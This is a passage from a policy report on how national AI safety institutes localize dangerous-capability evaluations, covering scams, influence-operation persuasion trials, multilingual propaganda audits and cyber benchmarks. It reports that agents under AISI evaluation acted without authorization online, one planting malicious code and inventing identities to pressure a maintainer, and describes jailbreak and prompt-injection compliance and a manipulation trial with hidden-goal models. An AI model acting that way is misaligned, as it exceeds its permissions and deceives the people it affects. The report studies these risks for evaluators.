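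The written report's detailed results identify Model E as the model that was sensitive to randomness, but its list of key findings identifies Model F instead. Either way, the practical advice is to try several settings on a few tasks before running the full test.

Faults in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, appeared in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. One task failed repeatedly because its instructions gave the wrong file name. If institutes in two countries ran the same benchmark on different machines, they could mistake faults like these for a difference in the models or in the languages.

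The finding about token limits is out of date. Neither model benefited much from more than a million tokens, but GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million on each Zero Energy run. An institute that copied the 2025 limit of 2.5 million would stop a current model long before it finished and wrongly report that the model couldn't do the task.

### Who misuses the models

Developers' reports on misuse show some of the attackers that evaluators might want to model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cyberattacks, scams and other activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the cases include a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organizations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools to exploit software flaws, and break-ins by affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. A year earlier,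 Anthropic had described both a group linked to China and North Korean operatives who committed employment fraud. The targets in that report included organizations in the United States and Vietnam, according to The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware*. Anthropic (2025) also listed a romance-scam bot, a service for creating false identities and a shop for stolen payment cards among its fraud cases.

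Attackers in these cases come from several countries, and some of them attack targets abroad. But differences in their skill, organization and purpose would change a test more than differences in nationality. The Chinese undergraduates resemble the talented computer science student in Magic's safety framework. Skill may also be becoming less useful for describing attackers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk actors now stand out by "orchestration", not technical skill. An evaluator who accepts this would focus less on an attacker's education and more on the software the attacker might use to run many AI agents together.

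None of this shows which countries produce the most attacks. Anthropic sees only people who use Claude, and it can report only those it catches. Google's threat researchers, whose 2025 report Seah and colleagues cite as evidence that criminals use AI to write phishing emails, face a similar limit with Google's products. OpenAI would see a different set of users. Adding up the companies' cases would still miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. That gap is becoming more important. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 and attributed attackers' lower costs partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access. A reseller can also hide the real customer's country from the developer.

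Company reports are therefore better for designing a scenario than for estimating how common it is. To estimate that, an institute needs police records, victim reports and data from local banks.

### Should Southeast Asia give priority to scams?

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, make the fullest case for prioritizing regional threats. They argue that estimates of uplift should reflect the practices and limits of specific groups, such as the criminals who run scam centers in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. They cite a UN estimate that hundreds of thousands of people work in these centers, many of them victims of trafficking, and another estimate that Americans alone lost $3.5 billion to these groups in 2023. They want AI safety institutes to work with experts from the region and to test safeguards in its languages. They also name terrorist groups and foreign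 spying as risks.

Some of the article is out of date. In February 2025, it described AI as having limited effect in cyberattacks and cited an experiment in which agents completed scams from start to finish 36 percent of the time. Agents have since improved, which makes the article's concern about automated scams more pressing.

A scam center in Cambodia that targets Americans needs convincing English, so an evaluator who tested only in Khmer would miss much of the harm. Tests of deception should therefore use the victims' languages, though tests of safeguards should still include the languages of the region where the scammers operate.

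The usual definition of uplift also fits scams poorly, because a scam center makes money from many attempts, most of which fail. Suppose its staff hold 1,000 conversations a day and 1 percent of the targets pay, which gives 10 victims. If a model lets the same staff hold 10,000 conversations, but only 0.5 percent of the targets pay, there are 50 victims. An evaluator who measured success per conversation would report that the model had made the scammers less effective. A better test would measure victims per worker or cost per victim. Knowledge of the region would help set the baseline, which depends on how many people a center employs, what languages they speak and how they divide the work.

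Scams belong in dangerous-capability evaluations even though no single scam causes large-scale harm, because the total harm is large and a model that increases the number of attempts affects it. A more serious objection to including them is that small institutes have few staff, and testing for scams might take people away from work on weapons that could kill thousands. This objection is weaker because a regional institute can rely on AISI's results for attacks on software shared across regions, instead of repeating the tests. For fraud, it could start from AISI's published method for measuring how models help with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

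The case for priority is therefore reasonable, but it rests on the size of the industry, not on any measurement of what AI adds to it. An institute could start with a small study of one kind of scam. The study would follow the methods that police and former scam workers have described, with volunteers in place of victims and a simulated local payment app.

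## Influence operations: persuasion in different countries and languages

Like a scam, an influence operation works only if people believe it. Those people read particular languages, already have opinions about local disputes, and trust some newspapers and institutions more than others. Local context is therefore more likely to matter here than for viruses or widely used software.

Evaluators have three main methods. In a controlled persuasion trial, they randomly assign people to talk with a model or not, then compare the two groups' opinions. In a compliance test, they count how often a model writes propaganda when asked. In an audit, they ask a model political questions and check whether the answers repeat a government's narratives. None of these methods covers the accounts, websites and audience that an operation also needs.

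### Persuasion trials in Britain

AISI and researchers from four universities ran the largest trials. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

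In the last experiment, effects ranged from 8.6 points for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 11.8 points for a March 2025 version. A 10-point effect can come from many people moving a little, so it doesn't necessarily mean that one person in ten changed sides. In the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the participant, such as age, party and existing views, added only 0.4 points on average. The most persuasive methods also tended to produce more false claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

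Persuasion doesn't require a leading model. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among replies from Llama 3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points, about the same as the older GPT-4o.

Personal information had only a small benefit, and Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customized messages in the United States were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. These findings may not apply to local tailoring, because knowing a reader's age and party is different from knowing about a scandal in the reader's town. Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded topics about named people and topics too specific to the UK to matter in, for example, the United States, so their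 results provide little evidence about the issues on which local knowledge would help most.

In another trial, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested was more persuasive on immigration than a video of a human advocate. The models' average effect was 0.203 on the study's scale, against 0.135 for the video. However, the video lasted at most a minute and viewers couldn't reply to it, so the comparison is partly between two formats.

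### Trials in more than one country

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots around three national elections. Each participant talked with a model that supported one of the two main candidates. The figures come from Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, which quotes Czarnek, and from Poland Insight.

| Country | Participants | Shift toward the model's candidate | Effect of barring the model from using facts |
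|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Over 2,300 | About 2 to 4 points | Not reported |
| Canada | 1,530 | About 10 points | Fell by more than half |
| Poland | 2,118 | About 10 points | Fell by 78 percent |

In the United States, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. The model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points according to Czarnek, but by 1.51 according to Poland Insight.

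The choice of contest may explain much of the threefold difference between countries. Scientific American reports that the largest shift came from a group of only 500 people in Massachusetts, where the researchers ran a similar experiment on a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. So the effect varied widely within the United States. Most Americans had heard years of argument about Trump and probably far less about psychedelics. An evaluator who compared a famous candidate in one country with an obscure proposal in another could mistake a difference in familiarity for a national one.

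The results on persuading people with facts can support either side of the debate about localization. Giving people many facts worked in both Canada and Poland, which suggests that the method transfers. But the facts have to concern local candidates, and a model may know few about politicians in a small country. It could invent them instead. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims made models more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. A model might therefore use invented facts to persuade people who are unfamiliar with a subject, but fail with people who know it well.

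All these participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

Google DeepMind ran a trial that included a country outside the West. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. They adapted the topics of public policy, investment and health to each country. Indian participants, for instance, discussed replacing farm subsidies with direct payments. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal, some talked with a model that was also instructed to manipulate them, and a control group read cards that favored one side. The researchers then measured changes in belief and in behavior, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

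Results differed between countries on every measure, and 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries were statistically significant. In the policy and health tests, Indian participants were more likely to take action, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one place may not apply in another.

That conclusion is sensible, but the analysis doesn't show that the model's effect differs by country. The test pooled the experimental conditions instead of subtracting each country's control-group result. It would therefore find a difference even if Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions whatever they had read. To compare uplift, evaluators would need to calculate the model's effect against the control group in each country, then compare those effects.

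The trial also suggests that tests of a model's willingness to manipulate may not show how persuasive it is. The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its policy responses when told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal, yet the two versions often changed minds equally well. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief.

### The same political questions in different languages

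Audits concern a different risk, which is that a model gives slanted answers to ordinary users without any attacker being involved. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Half of the statements favored Russia's position and half favored Ukraine's. The main measure is:

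$$\text{balance} = \text{average agreement with pro-Russian statements} - \text{average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements}$$

The scale runs from −100 to 100, and negative scores favor Ukraine. Scores were negative in every language, ranging from −70.5 in Ukrainian to −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Swedish scored −53.9, Russian −45.0 and Mandarin −42.7. When Chupilkin grouped the scores by countries' official languages, Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia had the most pro-Ukrainian scores after Ukraine.

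The scores also partly match real political divisions. Across 35 countries, they had a 0.57 correlation with the share of people who view Russia favorably. Chupilkin suggests that propaganda may enter the text used to train models, and cites evidence that Chinese state media appears in training data and that extra training on it can change a model's answers. But the audit doesn't trace any Russian narrative to its source.

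Weak language ability could explain part of the pattern. A model that barely understands Sango may give middling ratings to all the statements, which would bring the balance closer to zero. This can't explain the Mandarin score, since models are trained on plenty of Mandarin text. An evaluator could test this explanation by adding uncontroversial statements, some true and some false, in each language. If the model also rated those less decisively in Sango, poor comprehension would be the more likely cause.

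Training a model for a country doesn't guarantee that it rejects propaganda against that country. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared Google's Gemma 3 with three models built on it. Developers had adapted Lapa and MamayLM for Ukraine, and Saiga for Russian. For each of ten disputed narratives, each model assigned one probability to the factual position and another to the Russian one. When the researchers asked in Russian for a detailed analysis, Saiga assigned the factual position 78 percent on average, MamayLM 77.5, Gemma 70 and Lapa only 50.5. On the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, Lapa assigned the factual position 30 percent and Saiga 95.

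Kamińska and Klynina call this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox". The name overstates how general the finding is, because MamayLM was also built for Ukraine and did almost as well as Saiga. The results also depend on wording. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for this was much stronger but gave it a probability of 35 percent. With a more conversational prompt, it gave 75 percent. An institute that audits a national model should therefore use several wordings in each language the country's citizens read, including a hostile neighbor's language.

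The US government has used a similar approach to check Chinese models for state narratives. Such audits can show that a model's English answers don't represent what users see in other languages, but they don't measure whether anyone believes the answers. They also don't measure uplift, because a propagandist can tell a model which side to take.

### What real operations achieved

OpenAI's reports on operations it disrupted give some idea of what happens outside experiments. They use the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which rates the spread of an operation's content from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). The table draws on two OpenAI reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and on press accounts of a third, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

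| Operation | Targets | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone" | Argentina | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| "No Bell" | Sub-Saharan Africa | One page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| International Burke Institute | Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
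| "Dark Clark" | Latin America, especially Argentina and Bolivia | False claims that led to fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Its success seems to owe more to people and institutions than to AI-written arguments. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). A front organization employed local researchers, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators also impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events useful for propaganda (Lautman, *OpenAI Disrupts Another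 Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, 2026).

An Iranian operation in the same report also relied on other people's audiences. It used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. Its own social media comments got few likes or replies. A Russian network called Rybar generated posts in batches. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

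Persuading one reader is thus only a part of running an operation. If $R$ is the number of people who see the content, $q$ is the share who pay attention and $s$ is the share of those who change their minds, then:

$$\text{people persuaded} = R \times q \times s$$

Suppose a chatbot persuades 10 percent of attentive readers but reaches only 300 people, half of whom pay attention. It persuades 15 people. An article that persuades only 1 percent of attentive readers, but runs in a newspaper with 100,000 readers, half of whom pay attention, persuades 500. Persuasion trials estimate the effect on people who pay attention. They don't measure how many people a message reaches ($R$), and because they recruit and pay participants, the share who pay attention ($q$) is much higher than it would be online. The Breakout Scale measures spread, so even a Category 5 rating doesn't show that anyone changed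 their mind.

A model's refusal doesn't necessarily stop an operation either. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the operation went ahead anyway. It was part of a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. A test of whether the model would comply would have correctly counted the refusal as a success for the safeguard, but the refusal made little difference to the target.

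Like Anthropic's misuse cases, these are only the operations the company caught, so AI-assisted propaganda could reach further than the table suggests.

### Does persuasive ability transfer between countries?

The case for applying evaluation results from one country to another is that models persuade mainly by giving people a lot of relevant information, which worked in Britain, Canada and Poland. Using people's personal details added little in Britain. A model that argues well about immigration in one country can probably do so in another whose language and politics it knows.

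The case for local knowledge rests more on operations than on trials. Dark Clark needed schools, local staff and officials worth impersonating. Poor language can also expose an operation. A website linked to the Burke Institute called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Slavic word for a traffic light, which a German reader would notice at once. OpenAI's models didn't produce that text, and a good model would be unlikely to make the mistake, so a foreign operator could get uplift from AI by using it to remove such errors.

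Both cases are convincing because they concern different stages of an influence operation. A model's ability to argue probably transfers fairly well between countries if it handles their languages well, although the size of the persuasive effect depends on the issue and the audience. Getting published, appearing local and finding an audience depend much more on the country. None of the trials reports separate results for a low-resource language, so evaluators have no basis for assuming that persuasive ability transfers to one.

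### What a localized test would have to measure

OpenAI and Google, the two developers whose approaches are clearest, do not measure uplift to this kind of operator before release. OpenAI leaves persuasion out of its capability thresholds and relies on investigations that usually find an operation after it has started. Google tests for harmful manipulation, and for Gemini 3 Pro it used a method from Akbulut and colleagues. Akbulut and colleagues tested a model that manipulates the person it is talking to, and they say they did not assess its use as a tool for producing content for influence campaigns.

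An institute could begin by adapting AISI's trial to include both issues that matter in many countries and issues that only local people care about, including the kind AISI removed. Each set would need its own control group. If the model did equally well on both, results from elsewhere would be a reasonable guide. If it did much worse on local issues, its persuasive ability would depend on knowledge it lacks.

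The baseline should be propaganda the operator could produce without the model. For a foreign group, this might mean a translated article or one by a hired local writer. Native speakers could read articles from each source, without knowing the source, and say whether they thought the author came from their country. Local editors who had agreed to take part could say which articles they would publish. These tests would show whether a model helps outsiders pass as locals, which a persuasion score doesn't measure.

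Reach is the hardest part to test, because evaluators can't ethically spread propaganda to see how far it goes. They could instead measure how many hours a small team needs to produce a set of articles, fake biographies and pitches to editors, with and without the model. Data from past operations could then give a rough idea of the audience this material might reach in that country. A small institute should probably start with the native readers and editors, because that study would be much cheaper than a trial with thousands of people and results from Britain or the United States can't substitute for it.

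## How institutes outside the United States adapt evaluations

The American institute has localized some of its tests. Between September 2025 and September 2026 it published at least six evaluations of Chinese models, and in two it measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives. Other countries have their own adversaries, languages and laws, but few of their institutes have built these into a test of dangerous capabilities.

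### The American evaluations of Chinese models

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its current name, CAISSI, follows an order of September 29, 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the order.

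In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told the institute to evaluate leading Chinese models. The first resulting report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Any country could run these tests unchanged, so only the choice of models makes them American.

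The measure of state narratives has local content. The evaluators asked the models questions about China and counted how often the answers matched inaccurate or misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. i-HLS, a security news site, reports that there were 190 questions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such claims as the American models. DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

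The institute enlarged the question set and added Spanish and Arabic for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

A difference between a model's Chinese and English answers doesn't prove that its developer censored it. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, so the fairest comparison is between Chinese and American models in the same language.

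American officials also chose which narratives to test, and other countries would choose different ones. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes an Estonian report that tested DeepSeek on Russia's invasion of Ukraine instead. When asked about the killings in Bucha, the model answered vaguely and added unprompted that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". An institute can easily adapt the method to another country because it has to replace only the list of claims.

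Later American evaluations moved away from narratives. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) covers ability and cost, and puts the model about eight months behind the best American ones. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds tests of cyber and biological safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks asking it to build working attacks on a piece of browser software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. NIST graded how fully the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether the biology was correct, so the result doesn't measure uplift.

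The institute didn't compare safeguards under quite the same conditions. It tested the American models with the companies' filters switched on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might apply to its service. This setup fairly represents what an attacker can download, but it is less informative about how carefully Z.ai safeguards the service it runs for customers.

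The institute's priorities may also depend on who is in office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to the White House. The institute has no permanent head, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to the story, it had also stopped publishing its research. Any halt was only partial, because the institute published an assessment of the newer GLM-5.3 on September 17, and NIST is now inviting comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

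The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with companies. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that have signed such agreements. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release.

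### What other institutes change

Institutes can localize an evaluation's participants, language, or targets, or only its choice of model.

| Institute | Example | What it localized |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Evaluations of Chinese models | The models and, in two evaluations, the political narratives |
| United Kingdom | Zero Energy; persuasion trials | Nothing in the cyber range; the participants in the trials |
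| Japan | Test of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code | Nothing in the test; advice to companies on using the result |
| South Korea | ROK-FORTRESS | Language, institutions and targets |
| Singapore | Red-teaming challenge | Languages, testers and the stereotypes they looked for |
| Kenya | Ten fraud tasks for the Network | The tasks, though perhaps not their setting |

None of these examples tests how a country's own laws, such as controls on laboratory supplies, would affect an attacker. Only the British persuasion trials had a local baseline, provided by a control group of local people.

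### Britain: early access without legal power

AISI has published more dangerous-capability work than any other institute outside the United States, and little of it is specific to Britain. In July 2026, AISI and the American institute tested Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The two governments could share this result because neither had adapted the test to its own networks.

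Shared software also encourages institutes to use each other's tests. AISI gives away Inspect, its program for running evaluations, and the American institute used it to rebuild a public test called ExploitBench. An institute that already uses Inspect can run a British or American test with little extra work, but a localized test still needs new tasks and graders.

No law obliges companies to give AISI their models, so its access is fragile. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. If this can happen to the institute with the closest ties to the developers, smaller institutes can hardly count on early access.

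An institute without early access can localize evaluations only for models that are already public, so it may find a local weakness after attackers have had time to find it too. Open-weight models are a partial exception because every institute can download them on the same day as everyone else. Institutes can also run these models without the developer's permission and keep them for later tests, so they are the easiest place for a small country to begin.

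Including real local services in a test is risky. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at AISI took unauthorized actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them. An agent connected to a working national payment system could do far more damage, so an institute would need to test it on an isolated copy.

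### Japan: a common test and local advice

Japan's institute dates from February 2024, and its secretariat is housed in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. *マルチターン自動レッドチーミングとAISI国際ネットワーク* (瀬光, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's engineers, describes joint tests with other countries and domestic work on software that automatically attacks a model over several turns of conversation.

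The Japanese institute's most relevant test was of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The institute used ExploitBench, which the American institute also uses. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model submits attack code, and a grading tool runs the code and scores how much control it gains, up to 16 points for running any program the attacker chooses.

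*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, explains that the first attempt went wrong. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, averaged 2.80. The evaluators found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it received no score on them whether or not it had written working code. They changed three settings that control how a model sees its own earlier reasoning, then ran both models again.

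| Model | Average score (of 16) | Tasks at the top level (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

GLM-5.3 went from the weakest of the three to the strongest. Earlier in October, the institute had concluded that advanced attack ability had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. This result made that conclusion outdated within a month.

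The episode supports using common tests. Z.ai reported about 8.7 points for GLM-5.3 and the American institute reported about 9.8, although the American institute took the best of three attempts on each task and the Japanese institute made only one. For GLM-5.2, the corrected Japanese score is 21.0 percent of the maximum and the American score is 21.4 percent. If Japan had written its own tasks about Japanese software, it would have had no outside scores for comparison, and a score of 0.61 might have looked like a real weakness in the model.

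Japan's institute instead localized how the result is used. It proposes a procedure called AI-MEVIS for companies that have more flaws than their staff can fix. When a test shows that a model can exploit a flaw, the company checks whether it runs the affected product, whether outsiders can reach that product and whether it has installed the repair, then decides what to fix first. The institute says it hasn't tested whether this improves companies' decisions. It also warns that a model that can exploit V8 alone may not be able to exploit a complete browser, which has further protections.

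The models and benchmark used in this test were publicly available, so Japan needed no special access. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation, sets no fines, and gives the institute no power to demand an unreleased model.

### South Korea and Singapore: local language and local content

With ROK-FORTRESS, South Korea's institute has come closest to localizing a test about weapons and national security, though the benchmark doesn't measure uplift. The institute does not appear to have published an uplift test for Korea. Such a test might start from Korean police cases and the suppliers that a Korean attacker could use.

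Since January 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act has required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to report the results to the science ministry. This requirement doesn't entitle the country's institute to test a model before release, and a developer could meet it with an English-language test built around a generic attacker.

Singapore has localized its evaluations more thoroughly, but for bias rather than dangerous capabilities. In late 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The participants came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, and included specialists in language and culture. They tested four models in English and in their own languages.

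The challenge suits the study of bias because people have to know a society to recognize its stereotypes. A remark that implies someone's caste may mean nothing to a grader in California. But bias is not a dangerous capability, and the method wouldn't transfer directly to weapons, because organizers can't safely invite hundreds of volunteers to look for working nerve agent instructions as they can for insulting stereotypes. The approach is more promising for fraud, since local people know what a normal message from a bank looks like, and organizers could use a simulated payment system.

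Singapore has also led much of the Network's joint testing, and in 2026 it published a paper on evaluating whole AI systems instead of models alone. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes that paper's advice, which includes building realistic test environments and representative datasets. A realistic environment for a bank's assistant in Singapore would contain local accounts, languages and rules. This advice therefore gives evaluators a reason to localize even when the model inside the system is the same everywhere. Like Britain, Singapore relies on developers' cooperation and has no law that gives its institute access to unreleased models.

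### Europe: strong powers and few published tests

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the British and Japanese institutes lack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, require changes and, since August 2026, impose fines. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they don't guarantee a test before release.

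The EU's code of practice for the most capable models names four risks that developers have to assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The list is the same for every member state, although the EU has 24 official languages. The EU's AI Office does not appear to have published results of any dangerous-capability test apart from its part in the Network's cyber exercise. Its powers would not prevent it from asking a developer for test scores in Polish or Greek, but it would first have to decide which risks those scores would matter for.

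France's institute, INESIA, brings existing state bodies together and has no regulatory powers. It graded French answers in the Network's multilingual exercise but does not appear to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation. Its main contribution to method is a paper on how to set priorities with limited money and access. As UK AISI summarizes it, evaluators should first settle what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if the light tests find something. For localization, this would mean translating a small sample of tasks before paying for a full national version.

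Germany has no tests to report yet. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute, DE-AISI, after a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. Wählisch describes a disagreement about the institute's scope. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to study only the threats that the most advanced models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, employment, health care and policing as well.

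The choice between a narrow and a broad institute would affect what Germany localizes. A narrow institute could take most of its cyber tests from AISI and focus its own effort on German banks. A broad one would have to examine how German employers, hospitals and police use AI, which is local work from the start. The government also hasn't settled who could order a company to act if the institute found a serious danger. Wählisch points to the federal cybersecurity and network agencies and the EU's AI Office as candidates.

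### Canada, Australia, Kenya and India

Canada, Australia and Kenya have contributed mostly through joint exercises. Canada's institute analyzed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, and has since published a paper on what evaluators should disclose. Australia helped run the cyber exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists five outside research groups that Australia drew on for the multilingual exercise, including a university institute and security companies. A country without a large testing staff can borrow expertise this way.

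Kenya added its fraud tasks to the exercise on agents. None of these three institutes appears to have published its own dangerous-capability evaluation, and none has a legal right to access unreleased models.

India's institute, which began in 2025, works through universities and other partners on topics such as bias and deepfake detection. It does not appear to have published any work on dangerous capabilities, and it has not contributed through the joint exercises because India isn't a member of the Network. This gap is notable because India has many widely spoken languages and a recent prosecution over an alleged ricin plot.

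### China's evaluators and the threats they name

China spreads the work over several bodies. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for government-linked organizations that do what the American and British institutes do. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identifies three that matter for testing and standards:

- The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank in the industry ministry, runs a set of tests called Fangsheng. They cover gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". One benchmark apparently also checks whether a model appeals for rights of its own, which relates to worries about loss of control.
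- Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institution, built SALAD-Bench. It covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and also persuasion and manipulation.
- TC260, a committee of the national standards body, writes frameworks and testing standards.

China has since announced an official counterpart, CnAISDA, a network made up mostly of the organizations in the review. Shanghai AI Lab's work has moved closer to that of Western institutes. In July 2025 the lab published tests of many Chinese and foreign models for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and several forms of loss of control.

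TC260's voluntary risk framework covers dangers also recognized in Britain and the United States, including cyberattacks, lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons, and humans losing control of advanced AI. Official commitment to testing for these dangers is less consistent. An early draft of TC260's standard for testing generated content mentioned biological weapons and deception by AI as long-term risks, but the first draft of the more authoritative national version left such risks out.

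Political content is the most distinctively Chinese part of these tests. TC260's standard covers bias, privacy violations and political control over what a model writes. Developers must complete a safety assessment and register with the authorities before offering a public chatbot that could influence opinion. China therefore has greater formal power before release than the United States or Britain, but uses it largely to control content.

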